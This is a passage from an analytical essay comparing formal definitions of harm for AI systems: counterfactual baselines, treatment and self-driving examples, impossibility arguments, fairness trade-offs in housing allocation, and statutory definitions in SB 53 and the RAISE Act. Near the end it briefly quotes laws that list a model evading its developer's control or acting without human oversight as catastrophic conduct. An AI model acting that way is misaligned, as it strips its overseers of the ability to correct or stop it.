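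The other baseline also has an odd consequence. Treatment 1 would have harmed nobody before treatment 2 existed, but would harm 16 percent of patients once treatment 2 became available, even though its effects on them would be the same. Richens and colleagues object that doctors would normally describe treatment 1 as less effective for those patients, not as harmful to them. They call this measure "max harm" because it compares each patient's result with the best that any option could have achieved. They accept that it may suit a doctor who can see a patient's traits and is expected to act on them.

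The figure of 16 percent also depends on how treatment 2 works, even though the patients it counts never took that drug. Beckers and colleagues do not write out the equations, but their reasoning about the 40 patients whom nothing could save assumes that treatment 2 does not cure allergic patients' disease. Suppose instead that it cures the disease but kills the patient through a separate reaction. A patient on treatment 1 has no such reaction, so the definition permits holding the reaction at "absent" while switching him to treatment 2. He then survives, so treatment 1 counts as a cause of all 200 deaths, and both treatments harm 20 percent of patients.

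### What a trial can show

All four figures rely on hidden traits, whereas a trial supplies only survival rates. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, give the limits that these rates place on the share of patients whom a treatment saves. With $y_t$ for recovery with treatment and $y_c$ for recovery without it,

$$\max\{0,\;P(y_t)-P(y_c)\} \;\le\; P(\text{benefit}) \;\le\; \min\{P(y_t),\;1-P(y_c)\}$$

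A treatment can't save more people than survive with it, or more than would die without it. If 80 percent of patients survive with the treatment and 50 percent survive without it, it saves at most 50 percent. The share it saves minus the share it kills must equal the 30-point rise in survival, so it saves between 30 and 50 percent and kills between 0 and 20 percent. For either treatment, different assumptions about the hidden traits allowed this same range of deaths.

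Beckers and colleagues' figures also lie between 0 and 20 percent, since only the 20 percent who die could have been harmed. The trial is therefore compatible with all four figures. A larger trial would measure the survival rates more precisely but would not narrow the range.

Knowing more about the patients can narrow the range, because the same limits apply within any group. Suppose a blood test divides the patients into two halves. In one half, treatment 2 raises survival from 10 to 90 percent, so it kills at most 10 percent of them. In the other, it lowers survival from 90 to 70 percent, so it kills between 20 and 30 percent. Overall survival still rises from 50 to 80 percent, but now the treatment must kill between 10 and 20 percent of all patients. The test also identifies the half who should not take the treatment.

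Assumptions can narrow the range as well. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) drops the assumption that hidden traits determine each patient's outcome, and allows the outcome to depend partly on chance even when every cause is fixed. Watson and Beckers prove that this alone doesn't change the limits. But if the model contains only the treatment and survival, with no hidden causes, then what happens to a patient with treatment is independent of what would have happened without it. The harmed share is then the chance of dying with treatment times the chance of living without it. This is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent for both treatments, so the difference in harm between them disappears.

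Watson and Beckers also consider a compromise in which hidden causes exist but none guarantees an outcome. If every patient, treated or not, has at least a 10 percent chance of living and at least a 10 percent chance of dying, their formula gives a harmed share between 6 and 14 percent. This assumption excludes treatment 1 as Richens and colleagues describe it, because a robust patient who takes that treatment is certain to live. Data can sometimes rule out such an assumption but cannot prove it.

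### The dispute in precision medicine

Researchers in precision medicine, which tries to fit treatment to the individual, disagree about whether these unobservable shares should influence treatment. Mueller and Pearl think they should, and that data from outside the trial can help estimate them. In their invented example, 49 percent of patients in a trial survive with a drug and 21 percent without it. The figures are nearly identical for men and women, so the trial results alone are consistent with the drug killing anywhere from 0 to 21 percent of either sex. After approval, 70 percent of each sex choose to take the drug. Among men, 70 percent of those who take it survive, as do 70 percent of those who don't. Among women, 27 percent of those who take it survive, compared with 70 percent of those who don't.

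Any woman the drug would save either took it and lived or did not take it and died. Those two groups make up 18.9 and 9 percent of women, so the drug can save at most 27.9 percent. The trial shows that it saves at least 27.9 percent, so it saves exactly that share and kills no women.

Among men, 70 percent survive when they choose whether to take the drug, but only 21 percent would survive if none took it, so the drug must save at least 49 percent. It can't save more, because only 49 percent would survive if all took it. Giving it to every man would raise survival by 28 points, so it would also kill 21 percent who would have lived without it. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should have no hesitation about taking the drug, whereas a man has a serious decision to make.

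The arithmetic is correct if both studies draw on the same population and people respond to the drug in the same way whether they choose it or a trial assigns it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that recruitment and placebo effects often break these conditions. Their figures also imply, strangely, that no man would have done better by choosing differently. The men who took the drug and lived account for all the men who would live on it, so every man who avoided it would have died on it. Likewise, every man who took it would have died without it. The 21 percent whom the drug would kill had therefore all avoided it, and warning men in general could frighten away some whom it would save.

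Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule of treating a patient when treatment raises the average chance of recovery for similar patients. They argue in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) that nobody can observe a treatment's effect on an individual, even afterwards, so even extensive data on other patients can't fully determine the probabilities of benefit and harm. Mueller and Pearl agree that their own example gives exact probabilities only because of its particular combination of numbers. The two pairs disagree about whether it is useful to know only a range for these probabilities.

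Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) try to answer the argument in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*. They distinguish *counterfactual harm*, which depends on how an individual would respond to each option, from *interventionist harm*, which depends only on what experiments can observe. They claim as a general result that the two analyses always agree, so supporters and critics of counterfactuals would make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. For a doctor who weighs a death caused and a life saved equally, the analyses agree because benefit minus harm equals the change in survival. It is harder to see how they could agree for a doctor who gives extra weight to causing a death. That doctor would prefer treatment 1 to treatment 2, even though the two have the same survival rates.

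Beckers and colleagues locate the disagreement in that extra weight. They read Mueller and Pearl as suggesting that a doctor should treat only if

$$P(\text{benefit}) > (1+\lambda)\,P(\text{harm})$$

where $\lambda$ is the harm aversion from Richens and colleagues' formula. Dawid and Senn's rule is the case $\lambda = 0$. A doctor who accepts this rule can sometimes decide without exact figures. In the worst case that the trial allows, treatment 2 saves 50 percent of patients and kills 20 percent, so a doctor with $\lambda$ below 1.5 can prescribe it whatever the hidden traits are. Above 1.5, the trial leaves the decision open.

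### The car that must hit something

The definitions disagree more sharply about Bob's self-driving car, because that case involves no uncertainty. Bob's utility is 0.5 if the car steers into the fence and 0 if it does nothing and hits the stopped car. His default utility is 1. Suppose a programmer must make sure the car does not harm Bob. The permitted actions below come from applying the definitions, since neither team makes this comparison.

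| Rule | Steer into the fence | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cause no harm | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Cause no strict harm | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Cause no harm compared with doing nothing | Allowed | Allowed |

Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, steering is a harm but not a strict one. Doing nothing meets all three conditions for strict harm, because it leaves Bob at 0 when steering would have given him 0.5. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, if doing nothing is the default action, both actions have zero harm, because neither leaves Bob worse off than the default.

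A programmer could not prove that the car obeys "cause no harm", because every available action causes harm. A programmer could prove that the car causes no harm compared with doing nothing, but the same could be proved of a car that let the severe crash happen. Of the three rules, only "cause no strict harm" selects the action that most people would want.

Beckers and colleagues' measure of the size of a harm counts the mild injury and the severe one as equally harmful. It takes the gap between the actual outcome and the best outcome that an alternative could have caused, capped at the default. Steering scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because it is compared with the imaginary outcome in which the car avoids both the fence and the stopped car. Doing nothing scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, because it is compared with hitting the fence. If the fence injury were slightly worse, with a utility of 0.4, steering would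 score 0.6 and doing nothing 0.4. A car that minimized this measure would then drive into the stopped car and leave Bob with the worst possible outcome. Beckers and colleagues mention a strict version that would avoid the problem, since it gives steering a harm of zero, but they set it aside for simplicity because harm and strict harm rarely differ.

The car case also has the same causal structure as two stories in which Richens and colleagues reach opposite verdicts. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop Eve, shoots Bob to give him a painless death. Many people would say that the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not. Richens and colleagues get both answers by using path-specific harm for the theft, which leaves out the effect on Eve, and total harm for the shooting,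 which includes that effect because it was Alice's reason for shooting.

The method of Richens and colleagues gives steering into the fence a total harm of 0, and a path-specific harm of 0.5 if the user leaves out the effect on the other collision. Beckers and colleagues call the same act harmful but not strictly harmful. Both teams can therefore express the complaint and the excuse about the fence. They still differ about doing nothing, which Richens and colleagues can count as harmful only by choosing another default. If the default is steering, doing nothing has a harm of 0.5.

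### What each team says is wrong with the other

Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a medication to which the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient. But if the default is to follow clinical guidelines, and the doctor did so, the action equals the default and the harm is zero.

Richens and colleagues reply that the default need not be what the doctor ought to have done. Someone asking whether the drug hurt the patient is comparing it with no drug, and with that default the harm is positive. If the doctor followed the guidelines, zero harm compared with the guidelines means only that the action is no worse than itself. This answers the objection, but it makes the wording of a claim matter a great deal, because a hospital could truthfully report that its prescribing system causes zero harm compared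 with guidelines while patients died of the drugs.

Richens and colleagues' best counterexample to the rival definition involves a drowning soldier. His officer is on the riverbank and could swim out to him, but two enemy sharpshooters are watching. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put, and the soldier dies, as he would have whatever the officer did.

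Beckers and colleagues' definition nevertheless implies that the officer harmed the soldier. The sharpshooter who was waiting for a rescue attempt did not fire, and the definition lets us hold that fact fixed while imagining an attempt. Neither sharpshooter then shoots, and the soldier lives. Since killing him must count as harm, the default utility has to be higher than the utility of death, so the officer harmed him too. Requiring strict harm doesn't help. The soldier would also have died after a real rescue attempt, but the condition for strict harm can be met even when the outcomes are equal. It has to allow equal outcomes because Batman would also have died without his heart attack.

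In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, Alice keeps her golf club, which she has no obligation to give Bob. She doesn't know that Eve plans to rob Bob, or that Eve would not dare if he were holding a club. Eve robs him. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the robbery counts as harm only if the default utility is higher than Bob's utility when he is robbed without a club. But then Alice harmed Bob too, since he would have been better off with the club. With default actions, the user can set Alice's default to keeping the club and Eve's to not robbing anyone. Someone using Beckers and colleagues' definition could set up a separate model for each person, with its own default, but then the default would describe what each agent owed Bob more than how well off Bob should be.

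A default utility also has difficulty with losses that somebody else repays. Suppose Bob has a dollar, Alice steals 50 dollars through his credit card, and Eve then gives him 50 dollars. Bob still has his dollar. If the default is the dollar he started with, he is not below it, so by this definition Alice did not harm him. To count the theft as a harm of 50, the default must be at least 51 dollars, and a larger theft would need a higher default. Path-specific harm handles this case by leaving out Eve's gift.

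The teams also disagree about how practical it is to compute harm. Richens and colleagues point out that searching over all actions and all sets of variables to hold fixed would not work even for their drug-dose model, where the dose can take any value in a range. Beckers and colleagues expect most models to be small, and add that but-for causation often suffices, which makes the calculation much faster. It probably does suffice in many practical cases, but using it means giving up the wider definition of cause that gave the right answer in the Batman case.

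### Different verdicts and conditions that no action meets

Definitions of harm can disagree without creating an impossibility. Treatment 2 can harm 10 percent of patients by one definition and 20 percent by the other, and a hospital could publish both figures with an explanation of each. The fairness theorems, by contrast, concern requirements that no imperfect tool can satisfy together when base rates differ. In the treatment example, a doctor who can choose among all three options faces no such conflict, because treatment 1 is less harmful than treatment 2 by both definitions and no option is less harmful than treatment 1 by either.

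The conflict appears if treatment 1 runs out. Suppose the hospital adopts two rules: never leave a patient worse off than without treatment, and never leave a patient worse off than with treatment 2. If it gives treatment 2 to all 1,000 patients, it kills 100 who would have lived without it. If it treats nobody, 400 patients die whom the drug would have saved. Without more information, the hospital can't guarantee obeying both rules. With a reliable allergy test, it could treat only the 800 patients who are not allergic. Another 100 would still die, but treatment 2 could not have saved them. Perfect prediction similarly removed the conflict between the fairness criteria.

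Changing the default can also reverse a recommendation when the facts stay the same. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can stay on a medication that keeps her stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have surgery that either cures her completely or kills her. Suppose the risk of death is 10 percent. If the default is full health, the medication is certain to cause a harm of 0.5 and the surgery has an expected harm of 0.1, so minimizing harm favors surgery. If she has grown used to the medication and the default is 0.5, the medication causes no harm and the surgery has an expected harm of 0.05, so minimizing harm favors the medication. The doctor can't follow both recommendations, but this conflict comes from a disagreement about what the patient can expect, and explaining it doesn't require a theorem.

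A rule based on a single definition of harm can also forbid every available choice. Beckers and colleagues describe a parent who must choose which of two children will live. Whichever child the parent saves, we can hold fixed that this child lives, imagine the opposite choice, and get an outcome in which both live. The real alternative would have been equally bad, so either choice strictly harms the parent, and a rule against causing strict harm forbids both. Richens and colleagues' total harm can't produce this deadlock, because the default action never harms anyone compared with itself. The user could set saving either child as the default, and a rule against total harm would then permit that choice.

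## Is there an impossibility theorem for harm?

In the last example, a rule against strict harm forbade a parent from saving either child, but a different definition of harm removed the deadlock. The fairness theorems are stronger because they cover every possible tool. A comparable theorem for harm would prove that no definition of harm, or no system that avoids harm, can meet all of several conditions it ought to meet, each plausible alone. The theorem would also have to apply in ordinary cases, as the fairness theorems do wherever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

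### Objectives that use only outcomes

The most rigorous candidate is a theorem by Richens and colleagues about *factual objectives*. A factual objective gives a score $J(a,x,y)$ to each combination of an action $a$, a context $x$ (such as a patient's medical history) and an outcome $y$. The system picks the action with the highest average score. Standard machine learning works this way, even when the scores come from people who rate the outcomes.

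An action is *strictly harmful* if another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. A doctor with any aversion to harm would avoid such an action because the extra harm is needless. According to the theorem, for every factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes a top-scoring choice strictly harmful, even if the system can retrain after the change.

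Three assumptions matter. The first is that harm means a shortfall from a default action, as in Richens and colleagues' definition. The second is that there are at least two actions besides the default. The third is that outcomes matter enough that the best result of each action is better for the person than the worst result of any other. In medicine, the third assumption fails only for someone who cares more about which treatment they get than about whether they live.

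In the original model, treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10 percent of patients, though each saves 80 percent. Suppose a hospital learns this and adjusts its scores so that a survivor counts as 1 point, a death after treatment 1 as 0, and a death after treatment 2 as −1. Treatment 1 then averages 0.8 and treatment 2 averages 0.6, so the system correctly chooses treatment 1.

The two drugs' effects could be swapped in a second population, so that treatment 1 kills allergic patients and treatment 2 merely fails in some. Both still save 80 percent, so the average scores are still 0.8 and 0.6, and the system still chooses treatment 1. But treatment 1 now harms 10 percent of patients and treatment 2 harms nobody. If the hospital reverses its penalty, the system chooses correctly in the second population but wrongly in the first. If it removes the penalty, the two treatments tie, and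 the system may choose the harmful one.

Richens and colleagues prove that no factual objective can make the right choice in every environment. They construct environments in which each action's outcome rates stay the same from one environment to the next, but the number of people who do badly under one action and would have done well under the default varies. A factual objective gives each action the same score in all of these environments, even though the right choice differs between them.

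The theorem needs a qualification missing from its statement. A system whose objective gives a point for the default action and nothing for any other will always choose the default, which never causes harm because harm is measured against it. The proof excludes this case by restricting which actions the system may choose. The exception has little practical value, because a system that never recommends treatment would not help a hospital choose treatments. It resembles the score that satisfies the fairness criteria by giving everyone the same number.

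Recording more about each outcome would only partly help. The hospital could handle the swap by recording causes of death and penalizing every death from an allergic reaction, whichever drug caused it. But it still could not tell whether the allergic patients would have survived untreated, which determines how many of them the drug harmed by this definition.

#### The way out, and what it requires

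Richens and colleagues also prove that their harm-averse objective, which subtracts $\lambda$ times the harm from the utility, is not strictly harmful in any environment. If another action had at least as much expected utility and less expected harm, it would have a higher score, and the system would choose it instead. So avoiding needless harm in every environment conflicts with using only outcomes, but it is possible without that restriction.

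This solves less than it seems to, because a system with the harm-averse objective needs the correct causal model of its environment. In the example, the two populations have identical survival rates under every option, so a system that learns only from those rates can't tell which population it is treating. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI system's expected harm using the system's own internal model. By that measure, a system with the wrong model could have an expected harm of zero while killing people.

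Richens and colleagues suggest penalizing the largest harm consistent with the data when the model is unknown. The survival rates are consistent with either treatment killing up to 20 percent of patients, so the system would count a harm of 20 percent for both. This guarantees that the system never exceeds its chosen ratio of harm to benefit, but it leaves treatments 1 and 2 tied, so the system may still choose the more harmful one.

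The theorem also differs from the fairness theorems in how often it applies. When two groups have different base rates, every imperfect tool violates at least one fairness criterion on the data at hand. Richens and colleagues prove only that every factual objective goes wrong in some environment. They don't estimate how likely that environment is, and a hospital whose patients and drugs stay the same may never encounter it.

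### Can a specification contain everything about harm?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a more sweeping claim, that nobody can write a complete specification of harm. The argument uses information theory. Suppose someone picks a case at random and asks whether it is harmful. The *entropy* of harm, $H(O)$, measures how uncertain the answer is, in bits. It is 1 bit if half of the cases are harmful and less if harmful cases are rarer or more common than that. The *mutual information*, $I(O;I)$, measures how much of this uncertainty disappears for someone who has the specification. Young's central theorem is that, if the truth about harm is external to the specification,

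$$I(O;I) < H(O)$$

The proof's first step is that the truth about harm, because it is external, contains information that is not in the specification. The second is that a perfect specification would contain all of that information, which is a contradiction. But the first step assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. "External" could just mean that the specification doesn't decide what counts as harm, and a specification can exactly copy something it doesn't decide. For example, a government's list of banned pathogens is external to the software in a DNA synthesizer, but the software can still include the whole list.

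A small example contradicts the theorem. Suppose there are ten possible cases, five of them harmful, so the entropy is 1 bit. One of the 1,024 ways to label the cases as harmful or harmless is right. A specification that lists the cases with those labels removes all the uncertainty, so the mutual information is also 1 bit and there is no gap. The same holds for any finite number of cases. Finding the right labels might be extremely difficult, but that doesn't affect the result, because Young's theorem is about what a specification can contain.

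Young compares the result to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. No program can answer that question correctly for every program, because one can use any proposed program to build a case that it gets wrong. Young's proof gives no comparable way to turn a proposed definition of harm into a case that the definition misses.

#### Ambiguity and disagreement

Young also argues from ambiguity. People who use the word "harm" may have physical injury, emotional distress or economic damage in mind. Young's *semantic entropy* measures how widely the meanings vary:

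$$H(S) = -\sum_m P(m)\log_2 P(m)$$

If half of people mean physical injury by "harm", a quarter mean distress and a quarter mean economic damage, the word's semantic entropy is 1.5 bits. Young conjectures that whenever the entropy is above zero, no formal system can guarantee agreement with the truth about harm.

The supporting argument is wrong to conclude that a specification can't capture all of the truth about harm just because that truth is uncertain. A coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a note of how the coin landed captures all of it. Ambiguity is also in tension with the central theorem, which assumes that every case has one correct label. People who mean different things by "harm" may disagree about the label, so a programmer has to decide whose meaning to use. That decision removes the ambiguity, although some people will object to it.

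Young proposes dividing $I(O;I)$ by $H(O)$ to measure how well a system's specification matches the truth. In Young's example, 1,000 medical triage decisions have an entropy of 0.8 bits, of which the system captures 0.4. This ratio could be a useful test score, but Young treats the 0.8 bits as a sign of disagreement between people. The entropy would also be 0.8 bits if everyone agreed that the same 243 of the 1,000 decisions were harmful.

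Young acknowledges that the proof relies on assumptions about formal systems and external reference that others could challenge. The paper's more practical arguments are better. Nobody can check that a list of harms is complete without some independent idea of harm, and people's ideas of harm change, for example when they begin to count emotional harm. A finite set of examples also doesn't determine how to label cases nobody has considered. These are good reasons to expect gaps in any specification of harm for a general-purpose system, but they don't prove that gaps are unavoidable.

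### Harm to many people

In another of Young's examples, a triage system told to minimize harm must choose between five patients with moderate injuries and one with a severe injury. It could minimize the total harm or the worst harm to any one person, and the word "harm" doesn't determine which. Such disagreements remain even when everyone accepts the same definition of harm to an individual.

The usual way to measure a policy's total harm is to add up everyone's expected harm. Beckers and colleagues describe two policies that this method rates as equally harmful. One is certain to harm one particular person by one unit. The other gives each of $n$ people a $1/n$ chance of one unit of harm. The total expected harm is 1 in both cases, but many people find it more troubling to single out one victim.

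#### Weighting the probabilities

Beckers and colleagues discuss a proposal by Heidari and colleagues to replace each probability $p_i$ with a weighted version $w(p_i)$, based on how people perceive risks. The total harm of a policy becomes

$$w(p_1)+w(p_2)+\dots+w(p_n)$$

Heidari and colleagues use a function that overweights small probabilities and underweights larger ones. Beckers and colleagues say this works well for the government policies that Heidari and colleagues study.

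A probability weighting function doesn't always match the aversion to singling out one victim. Suppose the function counts a probability of 1 as 1, a probability of one-half as 0.42, and a probability of 1 in 1,000 as 5 in 1,000. Harming one person for certain scores 1. Dividing the risk equally between two people scores 0.84, so sharing the risk ranks as better. But dividing it among 1,000 people scores 5, so harming one person for certain ranks as better. For sharing among 1,000 people to rank as better, the function would have to underweight small probabilities.

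Beckers and colleagues argue that people do both. In one of their examples, a carmaker must choose the speed of its driverless cars. Driving at the speed limit carries a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a fatal crash on each trip, and driving at 80 percent of the limit halves that chance. Death has a utility of −1,000,000, and a slower trip lowers utility by 0.1. With a default utility of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 for the faster car and 0.1 for the slower one, yet most people in the example want the faster car. If a 1 in 2,000,000 chance is treated as zero, the faster car's harm becomes 0 and the slower car's stays at 0.1, which reverses the result.

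This is a poor way to assess a fleet of cars, though it may describe what buyers want. Over 10 billion trips, the faster cars would cause about 5,000 more deaths, and the weighted total would include none of them. Overweighting can be as harmful. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found that this significantly increased deaths. Beckers and colleagues suspect that some underweighting reflects a reasonable willingness to accept the risks of normal life, and they leave it to policymakers to decide when to follow people's perceptions.

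#### Protecting groups

Another proposal from Beckers and colleagues sums everyone's harm and adds a penalty $\alpha$ if some group's average harm exceeds the overall average by more than a margin $\beta$. Suppose a policy harms 1,000 of 100,000 people by one unit each. If all 1,000 live in a poor neighborhood of 5,000 people, the average harm is 0.2 there and 0.01 overall. If they are spread evenly across the population, both averages are 0.01. With a margin of 0.1, only the first case incurs the penalty.

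The protected groups can be very small, even single people. The penalty then captures the objection to singling out a victim, because that person's expected harm is 1 while the average is $1/n$. But somebody has to choose the groups, the margin and the penalty in advance. If every available policy harms some protected group too much, they all incur the penalty, and only the total harm distinguishes them.

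Beckers and colleagues also use default utilities to avoid an unwelcome result of adding up utilities. Billy, who is healthy, walks past a hospital where five patients will die without transplants. Maximizing total utility favors killing Billy for his organs. Beckers and colleagues argue that if everyone's default is to continue in their current state of health, taking his organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. But this only works if the patients' current state includes the fact that they are about to die. If everyone's default is staying alive, leaving Billy alone harms five people and killing him harms one, so minimizing harm would require killing him.

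### A cycle of harms

One argument about many people does have the form of an impossibility proof. Beckers and colleagues attribute it to Norcross, who considers three events:

- One person dies prematurely.
- Five million people have moderate headaches.
- Five million people each run a one in a million risk of dying.

Norcross claims that most people would consider one death worse than any number of headaches. The headaches seem worse than small risks of death spread across many people, since people will drive to a pharmacy for headache pills even though driving carries such a risk. And those risks, which would kill five people on average, seem worse than the single death, as when a poisonous gas endangers a whole city.

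These judgments form a cycle, so no measure that gives each event a single number for harm can agree with all of them. The death would need a higher number than the headaches, the headaches a higher number than the risks, and the risks a higher number than the death. The proof doesn't depend on an unusual case, since a health chatbot with five million users who have headaches could face this comparison.

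Beckers and colleagues reply that there is no cycle, because the argument uses two different risks. People are used to the danger of driving and treat it as almost zero, but they overweight a new danger such as poisonous gas because it frightens them. The weighted harm is then highest for the gas, followed by the death, the headaches and the drive. This weighting makes the judgments consistent but violates another plausible condition, that equal chances of the same death should count equally.

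Someone could instead reject one of the judgments. If a moderate headache does any harm and harms add up, some number of headaches must be worse than a death. That is hard to accept, but so is treating two million headaches as no worse than one million. The conflict is real, but its premises are intuitions about particular cases, and the psychology of risk gives a reason to distrust at least one of them, because people can misjudge small probabilities. The fairness conflict is different, since the case for equalizing false positive rates in Broward County does not depend on that kind of mistake.

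### Rankings of whole populations

Philosophers who study population ethics, the comparison of outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, have proved many theorems based on such cycles. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that these theorems apply to AI systems that rank outcomes affecting people's lives. He draws on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, one of whose theorems uses these four conditions:

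- *Quality.* Some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members have lives barely worth living.
- *Dominance addition.* Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.
- *Inequality aversion.* For any well-off group, there is some larger, badly off group such that it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups had the same welfare, even at a level only slightly above that of the badly off.
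- *Egalitarian dominance.* If two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.

Suppose a population of 1,000 people with a welfare of 100 meets the quality condition, and lives with a welfare of 1 to 3 are barely worth living. Raising the 1,000 people to 101 and adding a large group at 1 makes the outcome no worse, by dominance addition. If the added group is the right size, a population of the same total size with everyone at 2 is at least as good as this unequal one, by inequality aversion. The same number of people at 3 is better still, by egalitarian dominance. So a huge population at 3 is better than the original 1,000 people at 100, which contradicts the quality condition.

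Eckersley thinks these theorems and the fairness theorems both arise because people value several things that cannot be reduced to one another. He expects similar results for other values. A system that learns from human feedback would not avoid the problem. If it ends up with a complete ranking of outcomes, that ranking violates at least one of the conditions, whoever supplied the feedback.

#### From impossibility to uncertainty

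Eckersley considers several responses, including making trade-offs between the competing values and accepting one of the unwelcome conclusions. He prefers to let the system be uncertain, and he proves how much uncertainty this requires. In one method, the system can treat two outcomes as impossible to compare, but it must then leave at least two of the comparisons in a cycle undecided. If the system in the headache example is undecided only about the headaches and the risks, it still ranks the risks above the death and the death above the headaches, which implies that the risks rank above the headaches.

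The other method assigns each comparison a probability of being correct. Any complete ranking must get at least one comparison in the cycle wrong, so the error probabilities must add up to at least 1. In a cycle of three comparisons, at least one must have an error probability of at least one-third. In the cycle with four conditions, this minimum is one-quarter. Eckersley's general limit for a cycle of $n+1$ steps is $1/(n+1)$.

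An uncertain system still has to act. Eckersley lists options such as doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better action, and he concedes that none is ideal. Doing nothing can be harmful, as when a hospital withholds the only drug it has left.

The theorems apply to any complete ranking of all possible populations, which makes them general but limits their relevance to harm. A hospital choosing among treatments for its existing patients never has to compare 1,000 happy people with a million barely happy ones. The formal definitions of harm also compare a person's welfare with a baseline for that person, which is hard to apply to someone who would otherwise never have existed. The theorems would matter more for a system that influenced how many people were born or how resources were divided between present and future people.

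### Equal treatment against two baselines

Choosing a baseline is a central problem for definitions of harm, and it also leads to a theorem when combined with group fairness. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022) study how to assign scarce services, such as kinds of housing for homeless people, in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*. For each person, let $u$ be the utility of the service they receive, and $u^{\min}$ and $u^{\max}$ the utilities of the worst and best services for them. *Improvement fairness* requires the average of $u-u^{\min}$ to be the same in both groups, and *regret fairness* requires the same of $u^{\max}-u$.

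Both criteria are plausible, since one equalizes how much the groups gain from what they receive and the other how far they fall short of what would suit them best. But for every person,

$$(u-u^{\min})+(u^{\max}-u)=u^{\max}-u^{\min}$$

The difference between the best and worst service for a person doesn't depend on which service they receive. If the average difference is larger in one group, no allocation can give both groups the same average improvement and the same average regret.

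Mashiat and colleagues apply this to 3,375 households in a regional homeless system. The services were transitional housing for up to 24 months, a rental for six months, and emergency shelter for a month or two. They measured each service's utility as a statistical model's estimate of the probability that the household would not return to homeless services within two years. The average difference between the best and worst service was 7 percentage points for households without children and 4 points for those with them. The table shows what these averages imply for three possible allocations, ignoring limits on how many households each service can take.

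| Allocation | Average improvement, without and with children | Average regret, without and with children |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway between worst and best for everyone | 3.5 and 2 points | 3.5 and 2 points |
| Equal improvement | 2 and 2 points | 5 and 2 points |
| Equal regret | 5 and 2 points | 2 and 2 points |

In the first row, households without children gain more and also miss out on more, so each group can claim that the allocation favors the other. Mashiat and colleagues found the same disagreement about the allocation caseworkers actually made.

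The choice between differences and ratios can also change which group appears to gain more. In one simulation by Mashiat and colleagues, three services have average utilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for one group and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.63 for the other. If people receive services at random, the second group averages 0.11 above its worst service, and the first group 0.10. But the first group's average is 1.5 times its worst result, compared with about 1.3 times for the second. They prove that equal differences and equal ratios conflict too, though only in a simplified setting with two types of people.

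The theorem about improvement and regret is as strong as the fairness theorems. It covers every allocation, and its exception, equal average differences between the best and worst services, is as restrictive as equal base rates. Better prediction doesn't remove the conflict, because the theorem already assumes that the utilities are known. But the conflict comes from requiring equality between groups. For a single household, the service that gives the largest improvement also gives the smallest regret, so either baseline can be used to choose the best service for that household.

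### How the results compare with the fairness theorems

| Result | What conflicts | When it applies | What removes the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness theorems | Calibration and equal error rates | Whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect | Dropping a criterion |
| Richens and colleagues | Scoring only outcomes and never causing needless harm | In some environment for every objective that would ever depart from the default | A correct causal model |
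| Young | None proved | Not established | A complete list of cases |
| Norcross's cycle | Three judgments about death, headaches and risk | Whenever equal risks count equally | Weighting risks or rejecting a judgment |
| Eckersley, from Arrhenius | Four conditions on the value of populations | For complete rankings of all populations | Uncertainty or dropping a condition |
| Mashiat and colleagues | Equal improvement and equal regret | Whenever groups differ in how much the choice of service matters | Dropping a criterion |

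None of these results shows that plausible conditions on harm to *one* person must conflict. The tipping example comes closest. It shows that no formula using only causal equations and utilities can give the right verdict in both the United States and Europe. This is a small impossibility proof, but adding a baseline to the formula avoids it, though people can disagree about which baseline to add. By contrast, no extra input would have let COMPAS meet both ProPublica's and Northpointe's fairness criteria unless it made the predictions perfect.

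## How is harm specified for AI systems today?

Lawmakers, AI companies and the designers of safety tests have had to define harm before philosophers agreed on a baseline, and most define it without one. They list kinds of injury, set a threshold above which an injury counts, or rely on a careful person's judgment. Each method misses some harms that another catches.

### Laws that count deaths and dollars

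California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

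- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act, as set out in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has almost the same wording. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the governor has signed the final version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. An intermediate version of Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* uses the same two thresholds. The governor of Illinois signed that bill in July 2026, according to a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's.

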